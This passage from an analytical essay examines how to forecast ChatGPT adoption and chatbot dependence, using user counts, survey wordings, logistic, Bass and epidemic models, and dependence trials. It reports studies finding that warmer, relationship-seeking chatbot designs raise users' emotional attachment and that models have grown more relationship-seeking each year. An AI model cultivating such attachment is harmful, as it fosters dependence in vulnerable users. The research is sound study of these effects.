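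Maier and Scherer also warn that if the latest data point is unusual, for example because buyers rushed to beat the end of a subsidy, it can shift the whole forecast until later observations dilute it. They advise forecasters to check for such a cause before updating, and to wait for more data if they find one.

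## What this means for forecasting AI adoption

AI chatbots have spread so quickly that several forecasts about them have already failed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT four years ago, on November 30, 2022.

### The count of weekly users

OpenAI doesn't publish a regular series of user numbers, but every few months its executives announce a round figure, usually "more than" some multiple of 100 million. The first two counts below come from *OpenAI says ChatGPT usage has doubled since last year* (2024), a post by the programmer Simon Willison. Willison (2025) quotes the next two from Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT. The counts for October 2025 and February 2026 come from The Keyword, and the one for July from The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The last comes from *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026),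 by the Russian business agency Prime.

| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users (millions) |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 |
| Late August 2024 | 200 |
| End of March 2025 | 500 |
| Early August 2025 | 700 |
| October 2025 | 800 |
| Late February 2026 | 900 |
| Late July 2026 | just under 1,000 |
| Late September 2026 | 1,200 |

In early December 2026, OpenAI still reported more than 1.2 billion weekly active users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

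Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that, by OpenAI's own account, its weekly user count can include the same person more than once if they have several accounts, devices or browser cookies. The company's milestones also measure different things. In June, American Bazaar (2026) reported that ChatGPT had a billion monthly users. The billion "active users" that OpenAI announced on July 31 covered all its products, according to News Central TV's *OpenAI Exceeds One Billion Active Users*. Two weeks later, OpenAI (2026) said its products reached a billion users a week. A forecaster who plotted these three figures as one series would see a plateau from June to August.

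### What surveys and payments count

Surveys of AI use in the United States differ even more.

| What is counted | Figure | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | 25% | October 2026 |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% | winter 2025–26 |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | 41% | November 2025 |
| Workers who used it every day last week | 12% | November 2025 |
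| Share of the labor force at firms that use AI, according to executives | 78% | November 2025 |
| Businesses that paid for an AI product | over 50% | September 2026 |
| Adults who say someone at home used AI in the past two months | over 50% | June 2025 |

Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compares three of these surveys and explains most of the gap between 18% of firms (the Census Bureau's figure at the end of 2025) and 78% of the labor force. The Census Bureau's survey gives every firm the same weight, regardless of size. Firms with 250 or more employees use AI the most, and they make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of the workers.

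FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses were paying for AI in September 2026. The figure comes from Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards and can see what its customers buy. It is about twice what the Census Bureau found in the same month, even though payment data should give a low figure. LPL Research's *AI Adoption Rates Will Likely Rise From Here* notes that they miss free tools and employees' personal accounts. Ramp's customers are probably keener on new software than the average American firm.

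The household figure comes from a Census Bureau survey described in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI — and how?* (2026). It is the loosest measure of adoption, because a household counts even if only one teenager in it uses AI for homework.

### Three wordings of one question

Every two weeks, the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Until the fall of 2025, the question covered only AI used "in producing goods or services", but in November 2025 it was broadened to use in "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that the measured rate rose from about 10% to 17% almost at once, because firms could now report AI they used in marketing or accounting.

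Allen finds that the change of question raised the measured adoption rate by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing, so no single multiplier converts the old series to the new one. The St. Louis Fed researchers tried to find one in European data, where the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it in production. That ratio implied that 34% of American firms used AI for any purpose in early 2025, when the production figure was 7%, and that 45% did in October 2025. The new question then produced a figure of 17%. The researchers suggest that the European survey catches more use because it lists eight specific technologies instead of asking one general question.

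Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* supports the new wording but quotes a Census economist complaining that the Bureau had to start from scratch. As a result, forecasters lost two years of data on a three-year-old technology.

The Bureau adopted the third wording on October 19, 2026, when an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" in the question. Willison (2026) quotes all three versions in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The overall rate was 24.6% in the last survey before the change, 24.2% in the next and 25.0% in the one after, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Among health care and social assistance businesses, it fell from 27.6% to 24.6%. The share of firms answering "do not know" has reached 13.9%, up from 10 to 11% in late 2025, but IBTimes UK's *More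 US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) notes that nobody has established a link with the new name.

### A ceiling for ChatGPT

The formula that estimates a logistic ceiling from three counts, applied earlier to Facebook and the American population, needs counts taken at equal intervals. ChatGPT's announced user counts meet this requirement for two past cut-off dates.

The first is the end of October 2025. ChatGPT had 200 million weekly users in late August 2024, 500 million seven months later, and 800 million seven months after that. In millions, the ceiling is

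L = [500² × (200 + 800) − 2 × 200 × 500 × 800] / (500² − 200 × 800) = 90,000,000 / 90,000 = 1,000

The second is the end of February 2026. The counts were 700 million in early August 2025, 800 million in November (the figure in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Marks 1 Million Business Customer Milestone*) and 900 million in late February, about three and a half months apart:

L = [800² × (700 + 900) − 2 × 700 × 800 × 900] / (800² − 700 × 900) = 16,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,600

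Four more months of data raised the fitted ceiling by 60%. Both ceilings are twice the middle count, as with Facebook's steady growth up to 2011. The table compares the two curves, and a straight line through the last two counts before the first cut-off, with the figures OpenAI later announced (all in millions).

| Date | Announced | Curve from October 2025 (ceiling 1,000) | Curve from February 2026 (ceiling 1,600) | Straight line from October 2025 |
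|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late February 2026 | 900 | 896 | (used in the fit) | 967 |
| End of July 2026 | about 1,000 | 959 | 1,043 | 1,183 |
| Late September 2026 | 1,200 | 972 | 1,094 | 1,267 |

The first curve's February forecast was almost exactly right, so anyone who tested it then on unseen data would have had good reason to trust it. Seven months later, ChatGPT had 20% more users than the curve's ceiling. The straight line was too high every time, though by September it was the closest of the three. ChatGPT has not yet passed the second curve's ceiling, but that curve's September forecast was about 9% too low only seven months after the cut-off.

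The second ceiling is also very sensitive to small changes in the counts. If the November count had been 810 million, the formula would give 1,117 million, and if it had been 790 million, there would be no ceiling. OpenAI reported "more than 800 million", so the count could have been 810 million, and the February figure is just as vague.

The formula gives no ceiling today either. With 900 million users in late February, 1,000 million in mid-July (slightly generous) and 1,200 million in early December, the denominator is 1,000² − 900 × 1,200, which is negative, so no logistic curve fits. The same happened in the spring of 2025, when ChatGPT had just grown from 200 to 500 million users in seven months, after taking about ten months to grow from 100 to 200 million. ChatGPT's percentage growth has sped up twice, which cannot happen on a logistic curve.

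Under the second wording in the Census series, 17.3% of firms used AI in mid-November 2025, about 19.7% in late April 2026 and 24.6% in early October. Adoption rose by 2.4 points in the first half of that period and 4.9 in the second, so this series has no logistic ceiling either.

None of this means growth will continue. The announced number has been 1.2 billion since September, and we can't tell from a figure this coarse whether growth has stopped or is continuing at a few million a week.

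### Calls that AI use had peaked

In the summer of 2023, commentators first wondered whether ChatGPT's popularity had peaked. The web analytics company Similarweb estimated that visits to ChatGPT's website fell by nearly 10% from May to June, the first monthly drop since the launch. But schools and universities had broken up for the summer, and OpenAI had released an iPhone app in May, which moved some use off the website, much as phones had moved Facebook's users away from Google searches. By November ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users, and in May 2024 visits to the website passed their previous record.

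The second claim used better data. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies*, a chart of Census figures for firms with more than 250 employees, averaged over six surveys. Fortune (2025) reported a drop from 14% to 12%. Wilkins called it a sign of a major slowdown in the Futurism article *Data Shows That AI Use Is Now Declining at Large Companies*.

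The dip may have been real, but the evidence was thin. Allen's figures imply that only about 440 large firms answer each survey. With 13% of them saying yes, the sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points for one survey and about 0.7 for a six-survey average. A two-point drop between two such averages is a little over twice the typical error of the difference. The chart had seven lines, one for each size of firm, and a new point every two weeks, so such a drop is weaker evidence than it would be if analysts had been watching a single line. The survey also weights the answers, which makes the errors larger.

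The old series ended that fall, leaving the matter unresolved. Under the new wording, Willison's version of the chart shows AI use among large firms rising from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The broader survey question explains the jump between the two series, but not the ten-point rise since February. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits two straight lines to the old national series and finds growth increasing from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. Poleg treats that date as exploratory because it was selected from the data.

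Ramp's payment data caused a similar scare when LPL Research reported that AI adoption among small and medium-sized firms had fallen in the months to September 2025. A year later, more than half of the businesses using Ramp were paying for AI.

### Forecasts that were too high

Some forecasts of AI adoption have been too high. The Information reported in July 2026 that OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The actual count was probably around 850 million, so the target was about 18% too high.

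The target looks like a simple extrapolation, whether or not OpenAI arrived at it that way. ChatGPT grew from 500 to 700 million users between the end of March and early August 2025. Extending that growth to the end of the year gives about 940 million users on a straight line and about 1,040 million on an exponential curve. The exponential curve is far less accurate over a longer period, giving 2.15 billion for late September 2026, nearly twice the real number.

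The Next Web called OpenAI's failure to meet its December 2025 target for ChatGPT users the first real sign that the company was struggling to meet its own forecasts, and CTV News cited stronger competition. Both explanations are reasonable, but ChatGPT then gained about 200 million users in two months, and by September 2026 it had passed the target.

Firms' own plans have predicted AI adoption better than any of the curves. The Census survey also asks whether a firm expects to be using AI in six months. At the start of 2025 about 9% said yes, and Allen found that adoption matched this by the end of June. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a study by Kathryn Bonney and colleagues, firms' answers between November 2025 and January 2026 implied that adoption would reach 22% within six months. By late July it was 21.8%. Six months is a short horizon, and a firm that has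 already bought the software is hardly making a prediction, but the survey collects information about firms' plans that no curve contains.

### Models made for AI

Few models of how AI adoption spreads have been published. Roman and Bertolotti (2026) list only a handful in *Toward a new AI winter?* before adding their own. The largest is by Dahlke and co-authors (2024), who applied an epidemic model to more than 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. They inferred which firms used AI from the text of company websites and mapped connections between firms from the links between those sites. Firms were more likely to use AI if they had ties to others with AI knowledge or were located near them.

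That finding is about who adopts AI and doesn't predict how many will. It also has the problem that Shalizi and Thomas described, because firms may link to AI companies for the same reason that they use AI. In addition, what firms say on their websites about using AI is partly marketing.

Other models measure something else. Lee and Oh (2020) fitted the Bass model to AI patents in the United States, so their ceiling is a number of patents. Phillips (2025) compared AI uptake at one American university with the benchmarks of classical diffusion theory and found it 2.34 times as fast. That ratio might hold at other universities, but it doesn't give a ceiling for adoption by the general public.

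Roman and Bertolotti's own model is the most ambitious, and it predicts neither a plateau nor a smooth decline. It describes a network of related technologies, each with its own supply (x), demand (y), investment (z) and market capacity (u):

dx/dt = bz − dx

dy/dt = ry(1 − y/u) − αxy

dz/dt = αxy − cz

Demand grows logistically toward its ceiling u, and supply uses up demand. Sales attract investment, which later increases supply. The rates b, c, d and r are fixed, and α (alpha) sets how strongly sales use up demand and draw in investment. The ceiling rises at a rate σ (sigma) when neighboring technologies are ahead, and it can never fall.

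For a single technology with a constant ceiling, α determines the outcome. Below about 0.001, investment is too weak for the product to take off. Between 0.001 and about 0.005, the market stabilizes, and above that it cycles permanently between boom and bust. In a network of ten technologies, Roman and Bertolotti set α at 0.001 and changed only σ. With σ at 0.001, the market reached a steady state. With σ at 0.005, it went through erratic booms and busts before demand collapsed to zero.

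A forecast of an AI winter (a period when funding and interest dry up) depends on a number that nobody has measured. Roman and Bertolotti say they chose their values to illustrate typical behavior and did not calibrate them to a real market. Their formula for the threshold has the initial market size in the denominator, so if they had set that size at 200 instead of 100, booms and busts would begin at half the value of α. This probably also explains why the network version is less stable, since its ceilings keep rising and each rise lowers the threshold. They find a resemblance to real sales data for NFTs (digital collectibles), but they judge it by eye. They do not claim that a new winter is inevitable.

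Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, drop contagion entirely. They model use as the sum of a novelty effect that fades and a practical benefit that grows:

A(t) = N₀e^(−αt) + U(1 − e^(−βt))

N₀ is the initial burst of curious users, U is the long-run level of use, and α and β are the rates at which novelty fades and usefulness builds up. Suppose 30% of a company's staff try a tool at launch and 60% will eventually find it useful, with α at 0.5 per month and β at 0.05 per month. Use drops to about 15% within four months, then climbs toward 60%. Someone fitting an SIR model in month four would predict that staff will stop using the tool.

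This is a useful warning about early dips, but Alpay and Alpay compare the model with logistic and Bass curves on a synthetic series, with an intervention on day ten. They also report a 12-week experiment with 850 users, in which usefulness built up about twice as fast when the tool was deeply embedded in software people already used. Twelve weeks is too short to estimate the long-run level U.

A forecaster could also borrow coefficients from earlier products, as marketers do. With the usual p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, a Bass curve starting at ChatGPT's launch would have reached 7% of its ceiling by late August 2024 and 22% by late September 2026. Dividing the announced counts by those shares gives ceilings of 2.8 billion and 5.5 billion. The estimates have been stable since March 2025, at 4.8 to 5.5 billion, but they depend on an adoption speed taken from products like televisions and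 dishwashers. That choice alone puts the ceiling at five times the one the three-count formula gave in October 2025. The announced counts are also of weekly users, whereas a Bass curve counts first-time adopters.

### Why a chatbot is harder to fit than a television

A household's first color television was a one-time purchase, and the set did much the same thing in the last year of the adoption curve as in the first. ChatGPT's product and price both keep changing. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of a billion users came with price cuts, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026), and the jump to 1.2 billion followed within two months. A curve fitted to the user counts can't show whether that jump came from the price cuts, a better model or the start of the school year. OpenAI also now pays for part of its free service with advertising, which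 helps keep it available to more than a billion people a week, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI*. If the advertising money ran out, the ceiling for free users would drop, and a forecast based on past user counts would miss it.

People also get AI without deciding to adopt it. OpenAI says new capabilities have a direct route to customers "through products they already use". Other companies put AI into search engines, office programs and phones. This bundling adds users without contagion. It also makes surveys harder to answer, because the manager of a small firm may not know that the firm's accounting program uses AI.

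Depth of use varies far more for AI than for televisions. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. They found that 69% of the firms use AI, but the executives average 1.5 hours a week with it, and nine in ten report no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI use it in three or fewer business functions. A firm that drafts the odd email with a chatbot and a firm that has rebuilt its customer service around one each count as one adopter. The number of adopters could therefore level off while use keeps growing for years, or keep climbing while most new adopters barely use the tool.

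Agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, further weaken the link between the number of users and the amount of use. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had 1.6 million weekly users in February 2026, more than three times as many as at the start of the year, according to ITdaily's *ChatGPT reaches 900 million weekly active users*. Each user may run one agent or twenty at once, and if every user went from one to twenty, the work done would rise twentyfold while the user count stayed at 1.6 million. The equations assume that growth comes from one person recruiting the next, so they leave out much of the growth in agent use. Allen suggests looking at token volume (tokens are the units of text that models process and that companies bill for), but public data are still sparse.

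### Whether users stay and use it more

A forecaster who fits a logistic or Bass curve to ChatGPT's users assumes that people stay. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in July 2026 that people also use AI more often and more deeply as they gain confidence, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*. The company found that people's use was higher six months after joining than at the start.

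Such a comparison can mislead if it leaves out people who quit. Suppose 100 people join, of whom 60 send ten messages a week and 40 send two. The average is 6.8. If the 40 light users leave and the others continue as before, the average rises 47% to 10, even though no one uses the product more. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing the share of each month's new users who are still active a year later, which would also give early warning of a decline.

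The share of ChatGPT users who pay has risen. In February 2026 it had about 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users, together 6.6% of its weekly users. If the 100 million paying users reported in December include both groups, the share is now about 8%. People who pay every month are probably less likely to stop using it, though a subscription bought by an employer is better evidence of the employer's commitment than the user's.

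The population survey in Allen's note allows an independent check, at least for work. Between November 2024 and November 2025, the share of workers who used generative AI on the job rose from 31% to 41%, and the share who used it every day rose from 9.1% to 12%. Daily users made up 29% of all users in both years. Since new users are usually lighter users, the steady share could mean that earlier users increased their use enough to offset the newcomers. It could also mean that newcomers and earlier users used it about equally. The survey results in the note don't follow the same people over time, so they don't show which explanation is right.

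## What this means for forecasting dependence on AI chatbots

Some people keep using a chatbot because it is useful, and others because they find it hard to stop. Counts of active users don't separate the two groups. Epidemic models of social media addiction could in principle be adapted to forecast the size of the second group, but they assume that one person's addiction helps cause another's.

### What researchers count as dependence

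*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) defines problematic AI use as use that a person struggles to regulate and that interferes with other parts of life. The idea comes from research on internet, smartphone and gaming addiction. Signs include constant preoccupation, distress when the activity is unavailable, needing more of it for the same satisfaction, and neglecting work or friends. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, a questionnaire that grew out of this research, covers lost sleep, hiding use from others and turning to ChatGPT to relieve anxiety.

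Other studies focus on attachment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures emotional dependence, meaning distress at separation from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) includes questions about whether people could imagine becoming restless or irritable if they lost access to their AI companion.

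Frequent use alone doesn't meet these definitions. A translator who works with a chatbot for six hours a day and forgets about it in the evening is a heavy user but not a dependent one. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* uses "AI dependence" in a second sense, to mean excessive reliance on AI for mental tasks such as academic work. A student who can't write an essay without AI may have a serious problem but feel no distress during a holiday without it. A forecaster who pooled both kinds of study would be combining different conditions.

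### Epidemic models of addiction

*Visual Representation for Patterned Proliferation of Social Media Addiction* (2023) divides a population into susceptible people (S), addicted people (A) and "inert" people (I), who have quit or decided against social media. With each group written as a share of the population, the equations are

dS/dt = −βSA − cS

dA/dt = βSA + δAI − γA

dI/dt = γA + cS − δAI

βSA is the transmission term from the SIR model. Addicted people quit at the rate γ, and susceptible people decide against social media at the rate c. The term δAI represents relapse through contact, in which addicted people draw in people from the inert group.

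Researchers need different evidence to estimate each rate. For β, they need records of who knew whom and who became addicted first. They could estimate γ by following addicted people until they quit, and c by following people who were never addicted. For δ, they would need to know whether people who relapsed had addicted friends.

The long-run forecast depends only on γ and δ. The susceptible group eventually empties, because everyone in it either becomes addicted or decides against social media. From then on, the addicted share moves toward 1 − γ/δ if δ is larger than γ, and toward zero otherwise. With γ at 0.2 a year, half the population ends up addicted if δ is 0.4, and nobody does if δ is 0.1. The infection rate β affects how fast addiction spreads at first, but not the long-run share.

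*Sustainability & Social Segmentation in Social Media Contagion* (2024) separates people who relapse on their own from those who relapse through peers. Peer relapse doesn't affect the model's reproduction number, which is the average number of new cases that one case causes when almost everyone is susceptible. This is because peer relapse requires an addicted person to influence someone who has quit, and both groups are tiny at the start. Forecasters therefore can't learn anything about peer relapse from early growth, even though contact with addicted people sustains addiction in the 2023 model.

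Relapse without peer influence raises the reproduction number. If half of all quitters relapse each time, the average addicted person goes through two spells of addiction and has twice as long to influence others.

Other models divide people into more groups. *Mathematical modelling, analysis and numerical simulation of social media addiction and depression* (Ali, Javeed and colleagues, 2024) finds that addiction persists only if the reproduction number is above one, the usual epidemic threshold. *A Mathematical Model SEABRQ with Optimal Control for Social Media Addiction* (Salsabila and Adi, 2026) uses six groups, including one for people with "brain rot". Each added group requires estimating at least one more rate. All four models are about social media, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent for chatbots.

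### Whether dependence passes between people

A direct test of contagion would follow groups of friends and check whether people are more likely to become dependent after a friend does. It would also have to rule out existing similarities between friends as the explanation, a problem that also affects studies of contagious adoption. The main chatbot trials and panels recruited separate individuals online, so they can't provide this test.

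The closest evidence comes from Suh, Hadley and Saha, who surveyed 114 American adults about their motives for using AI and measured problematic use a year later. In the later survey, they also asked whether people used AI because of social pressure, for example because many people they knew used it. Social pressure did not help explain why motivated users later reported more problems, but this reveals little about contagion because motivated users felt no more pressure than others. The correlation between pressure and problematic use was weak (0.20) and barely statistically significant. The questions were also about friends who used AI, not friends who were dependent on it.

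Other people's behavior could contribute to someone's AI dependence without that person copying it. *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use, describes a study of whether being ignored by parents and peers who are on their phones fosters AI dependence. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Living with AI Companions* that people who spend their social time on a chatbot leave friends and family with less company. If some of those friends and relatives then turned to chatbots themselves, dependence would spread through loneliness. Zhang and colleagues raise this possibility but did not test it.

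Contact could also spread chatbot use without spreading dependence. A person may try ChatGPT because a colleague recommended it and become dependent a year later for unrelated reasons. It would then be wrong to model dependence as contagious, because only the use of ChatGPT spread through contact.

### Four weeks with an assigned chatbot

Fang and colleagues, from MIT and OpenAI, ran the best-known trial. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 people finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they chose.

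Emotional dependence was low in the trial, averaging 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. People who used the chatbot longer each day ended with higher scores for emotional dependence and problematic use. But they chose how long to use it, so people already inclined to dependence may have used it more. A person's score after week one was the best predictor of their final score. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one raises dependence.

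Among people who spent the same amount of time on the chatbot, voice users had slightly lower dependence scores than text users. That comparison probably makes the voice versions look better than they are, because it leaves out any harm a voice does by keeping people talking longer. People with the engaging voice used the chatbot for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text users.

A companion study of ordinary use, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to find emotional content, such as users seeking support or expressing affection. It also followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Most of these users rarely or never had emotional conversations, but for a small number, such conversations made up more than half of their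 conversations. Emotional content mostly stayed level or declined over time, though it increased for a few users. These figures don't give the share of ChatGPT's users who are dependent.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of product design by adjusting a language model's internal activity to make it anything from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to different versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. People with the warmer versions felt about 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, even though those versions became less appealing over the month. Moderately warm versions produced the strongest attachment, and the warmest put people off.

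Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that they wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. One more person showed this pattern for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one. Combined with the reported odds ratio of 1.28, that implies rates of about 25% with a warm version and 21% with a cold one. Warmer design therefore raised the risk, but most people who showed the pattern with a warm version would probably have shown it with a cold one too. The category is broad, since a slight rise in sadness can count if liking falls. The extra risk was larger, one person in 11, when people discussed emotional topics with a warm version instead of politics with a cold one.

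Participants talked to a chatbot, not to one another, so contact between dependent people can't explain these differences. In the Bass model, the effect of a warmer chatbot is closer to independent adoption (the coefficient p) than to imitation.

Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included the comparison group that the MIT trial lacked. They assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion app, or playing word games. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a follow-up four weeks later, apparently of the same trial, in which the word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

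### Dependence after a year

The trials lasted a month or less, and dependence may take longer to develop. When Suh, Hadley and Saha measured problematic use a year after their first survey, the average score was 1.62 out of 5, and seven of the 114 participants (6%) scored above the midpoint. The participants came from an earlier experiment in which some had spent five weeks using AI for social and emotional purposes. A year later, those people reported no more problematic use than the rest, though a sample of this size could have missed a small effect.

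People's motives predicted problematic use better than their exposure did. Those who were more motivated to use AI, whether for company, escape, entertainment or practical help, reported more problematic use a year later. Using AI to manage feelings and difficulties accounted for 60% of this link, and frequency of use for only 18%. Some of the 60% may come from overlapping definitions, because the problematic-use scale includes turning to AI to relieve anxiety. The same survey also measured both emotional use and problematic use, so the study can't show which came first.

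Evidence on vulnerability is mixed. Having a mental health condition at the start did not predict problematic use in this small sample. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later AI dependence, while dependence did not predict worse mental health.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters and other personas, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Of those, 108, or about a quarter, had stopped using it. People who had used the service more intensively at the start were more likely to continue, and more likely to be using it for companionship later. These heavier users were also less likely to answer the second survey, so the share of users who quit may be lower than a quarter.

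Current users who were more engaged with their chatbots spent less time with other people in person and reported lower well-being. But the researchers measured time with others only in the second survey, and some people may have turned to chatbots because they had little company.

People who quit a chatbot often return to it. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes teenagers who tried to stop and returned days or weeks later. An epidemic model can include these returns as relapse, but in a survey that asks only about current use, the same teenager would appear recovered one week and dependent the next.

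### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, until then ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5, and many users objected strongly. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that some had treated GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist and called its successors cold and robotic. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, then announced on January 29, 2026 that it would permanently retire the model from ChatGPT, and did so in February.

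*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes users who described the change as losing a friend. One had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) reports similar grief in Japanese and English comments.

These reactions meet one part of the definition of dependence, distress when access ends. But they come from people who chose to post about the change, so they don't show what share of GPT-4o's users felt this way. A survey of randomly chosen users just before and after the switch could have measured that.

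The timing also doesn't fit an epidemic model. Users lost the AI model because of a company decision, not because their friends had left, and many became distressed at about the same time. Users may have encouraged one another to protest under the hashtag #keep4o, but that would have spread the protest, not the attachment. A count of distress cases would have shown a sudden spike in August, even if nobody had become more attached that month.

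Withdrawing a model doesn't necessarily end a user's dependence. Some users may have become attached to the new model, moved to another company's chatbot or stopped using chatbots. The public comments don't show how many did each, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate a recovery rate.

### How growth hides dependence

Even if everyone agreed on a definition of dependence, a survey of a growing service would underestimate the long-run share of dependent users. Suppose a chatbot's users double every six months, nobody leaves, and 2% of users become dependent after six months of use. At any moment, half the users joined in the past six months, so none of them are dependent yet. Of the other half, 2% are dependent, so a survey would find that 1% of all users are.

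The table follows such a service, which stops growing in month 18.

| Month | Users (millions) | Dependent users (millions) | Share found by a survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5 | 0.125 | 1% |
| 6 | 25 | 0.25 | 1% |
| 12 | 50 | 0.5 | 1% |
| 18 | 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 24 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 30 | 100 | 2 | 2% |

Between months 18 and 24, the number of dependent users doubles, although no new users join and each user's risk stays the same. A forecaster who applied the 1% share from month 18 to a stable population of 100 million would predict 1 million dependent users, half the true number.

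An epidemic model errs in the other direction. Up to month 24, the number of dependent users doubles every six months, as cases do early in an outbreak. Extending that growth gives 4 million by month 30, twice the actual figure. In this example, dependence does not spread from person to person, and the number of dependent users grows only because the number of users grew six months earlier.

The faster the service grows, the larger the undercount. The survey result would be 0.5% if the number of users doubled every three months, and 1.4% if it doubled every year. ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about half in the year to September 2026, and at that rate the result would be about 1.6% under the same assumptions. The undercount would be much larger if dependence took two years to develop instead of six months.

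People leaving can instead raise the share of users who are dependent. Suppose 2 million of a service's 100 million users are dependent, and a quarter of the others leave over a year, as in the Character.AI panel, while all the dependent users stay. The dependent share rises from 2% to 2.6%, even though no one else has become dependent.

A single survey also can't show how quickly people become dependent or recover. Suppose 0.2% of non-dependent users become dependent each month and 10% of dependent users recover. The dependent share of users settles at about 2%. It also settles there if both rates are ten times lower. But if a safer design then halved the rate at which people become dependent, the share would fall within a year to about 1.3% with the faster rates and only to about 1.85% with the slower ones. A forecaster who knew only that 2% of users were dependent couldn't tell which to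 expect.

### The data a forecast would need

Panels that follow people from the date they joined would solve much of this problem. If n(j) is the number of people who joined in month j, and h(a) is the share of them who are dependent a months after joining, the number of dependent users in month t is

D(t) = Σ n(j) × h(t − j)

where Σ means adding up over all joining months. In the example above, h is zero for the first six months and 2% after that, and the formula gives every figure in the table. It needs no assumption about contagion. The panel has to keep following people who stop using the service, and h should count them as dependent only if they still meet the definition.

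The questions also have to stay the same, which has been difficult even in careful studies. In their first survey, Zhang and colleagues asked people for their main reason for using chatbots, but in the second they asked for a rating of each reason. Suh, Hadley and Saha left out two questions from the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, added one and changed the answer options, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those of other studies. They also measured problematic use only once, so they could not observe anyone becoming dependent or recovering. Fang and colleagues first measured emotional dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any rise during that week.

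The panels would have to be much larger than existing ones. If 2% of people are dependent, a researcher needs about 3,000 respondents to estimate that share to within half a percentage point. With the 37% response rate of the Character.AI panel, that means recruiting about 8,000 people for each joining date. Among 114 people, a 2% rate would produce about two cases.

Researchers would also have to find out why people drop out of their surveys. In the panel run by Suh, Hadley and Saha, 74% of those who did not return had reported a mental health condition, compared with 47% of those who did. If dependent people were half as likely as others to answer a follow-up survey, a true share of 2% would be measured as about 1%.

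To test for contagion, the panel would have to include friends and record when each of them became dependent. Higher dependence among people who joined later would not be enough to show contagion, because they may be different kinds of people or be using a different product. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they had become more relationship-seeking each year. The typical 2025 model was fairly close to the moderate warmth that produced the strongest attachment in their trial. A forecast that applied the risk measured among people who joined in 2023 to those who joined in 2025 could therefore underestimate dependence, even if it did not spread from person to person.
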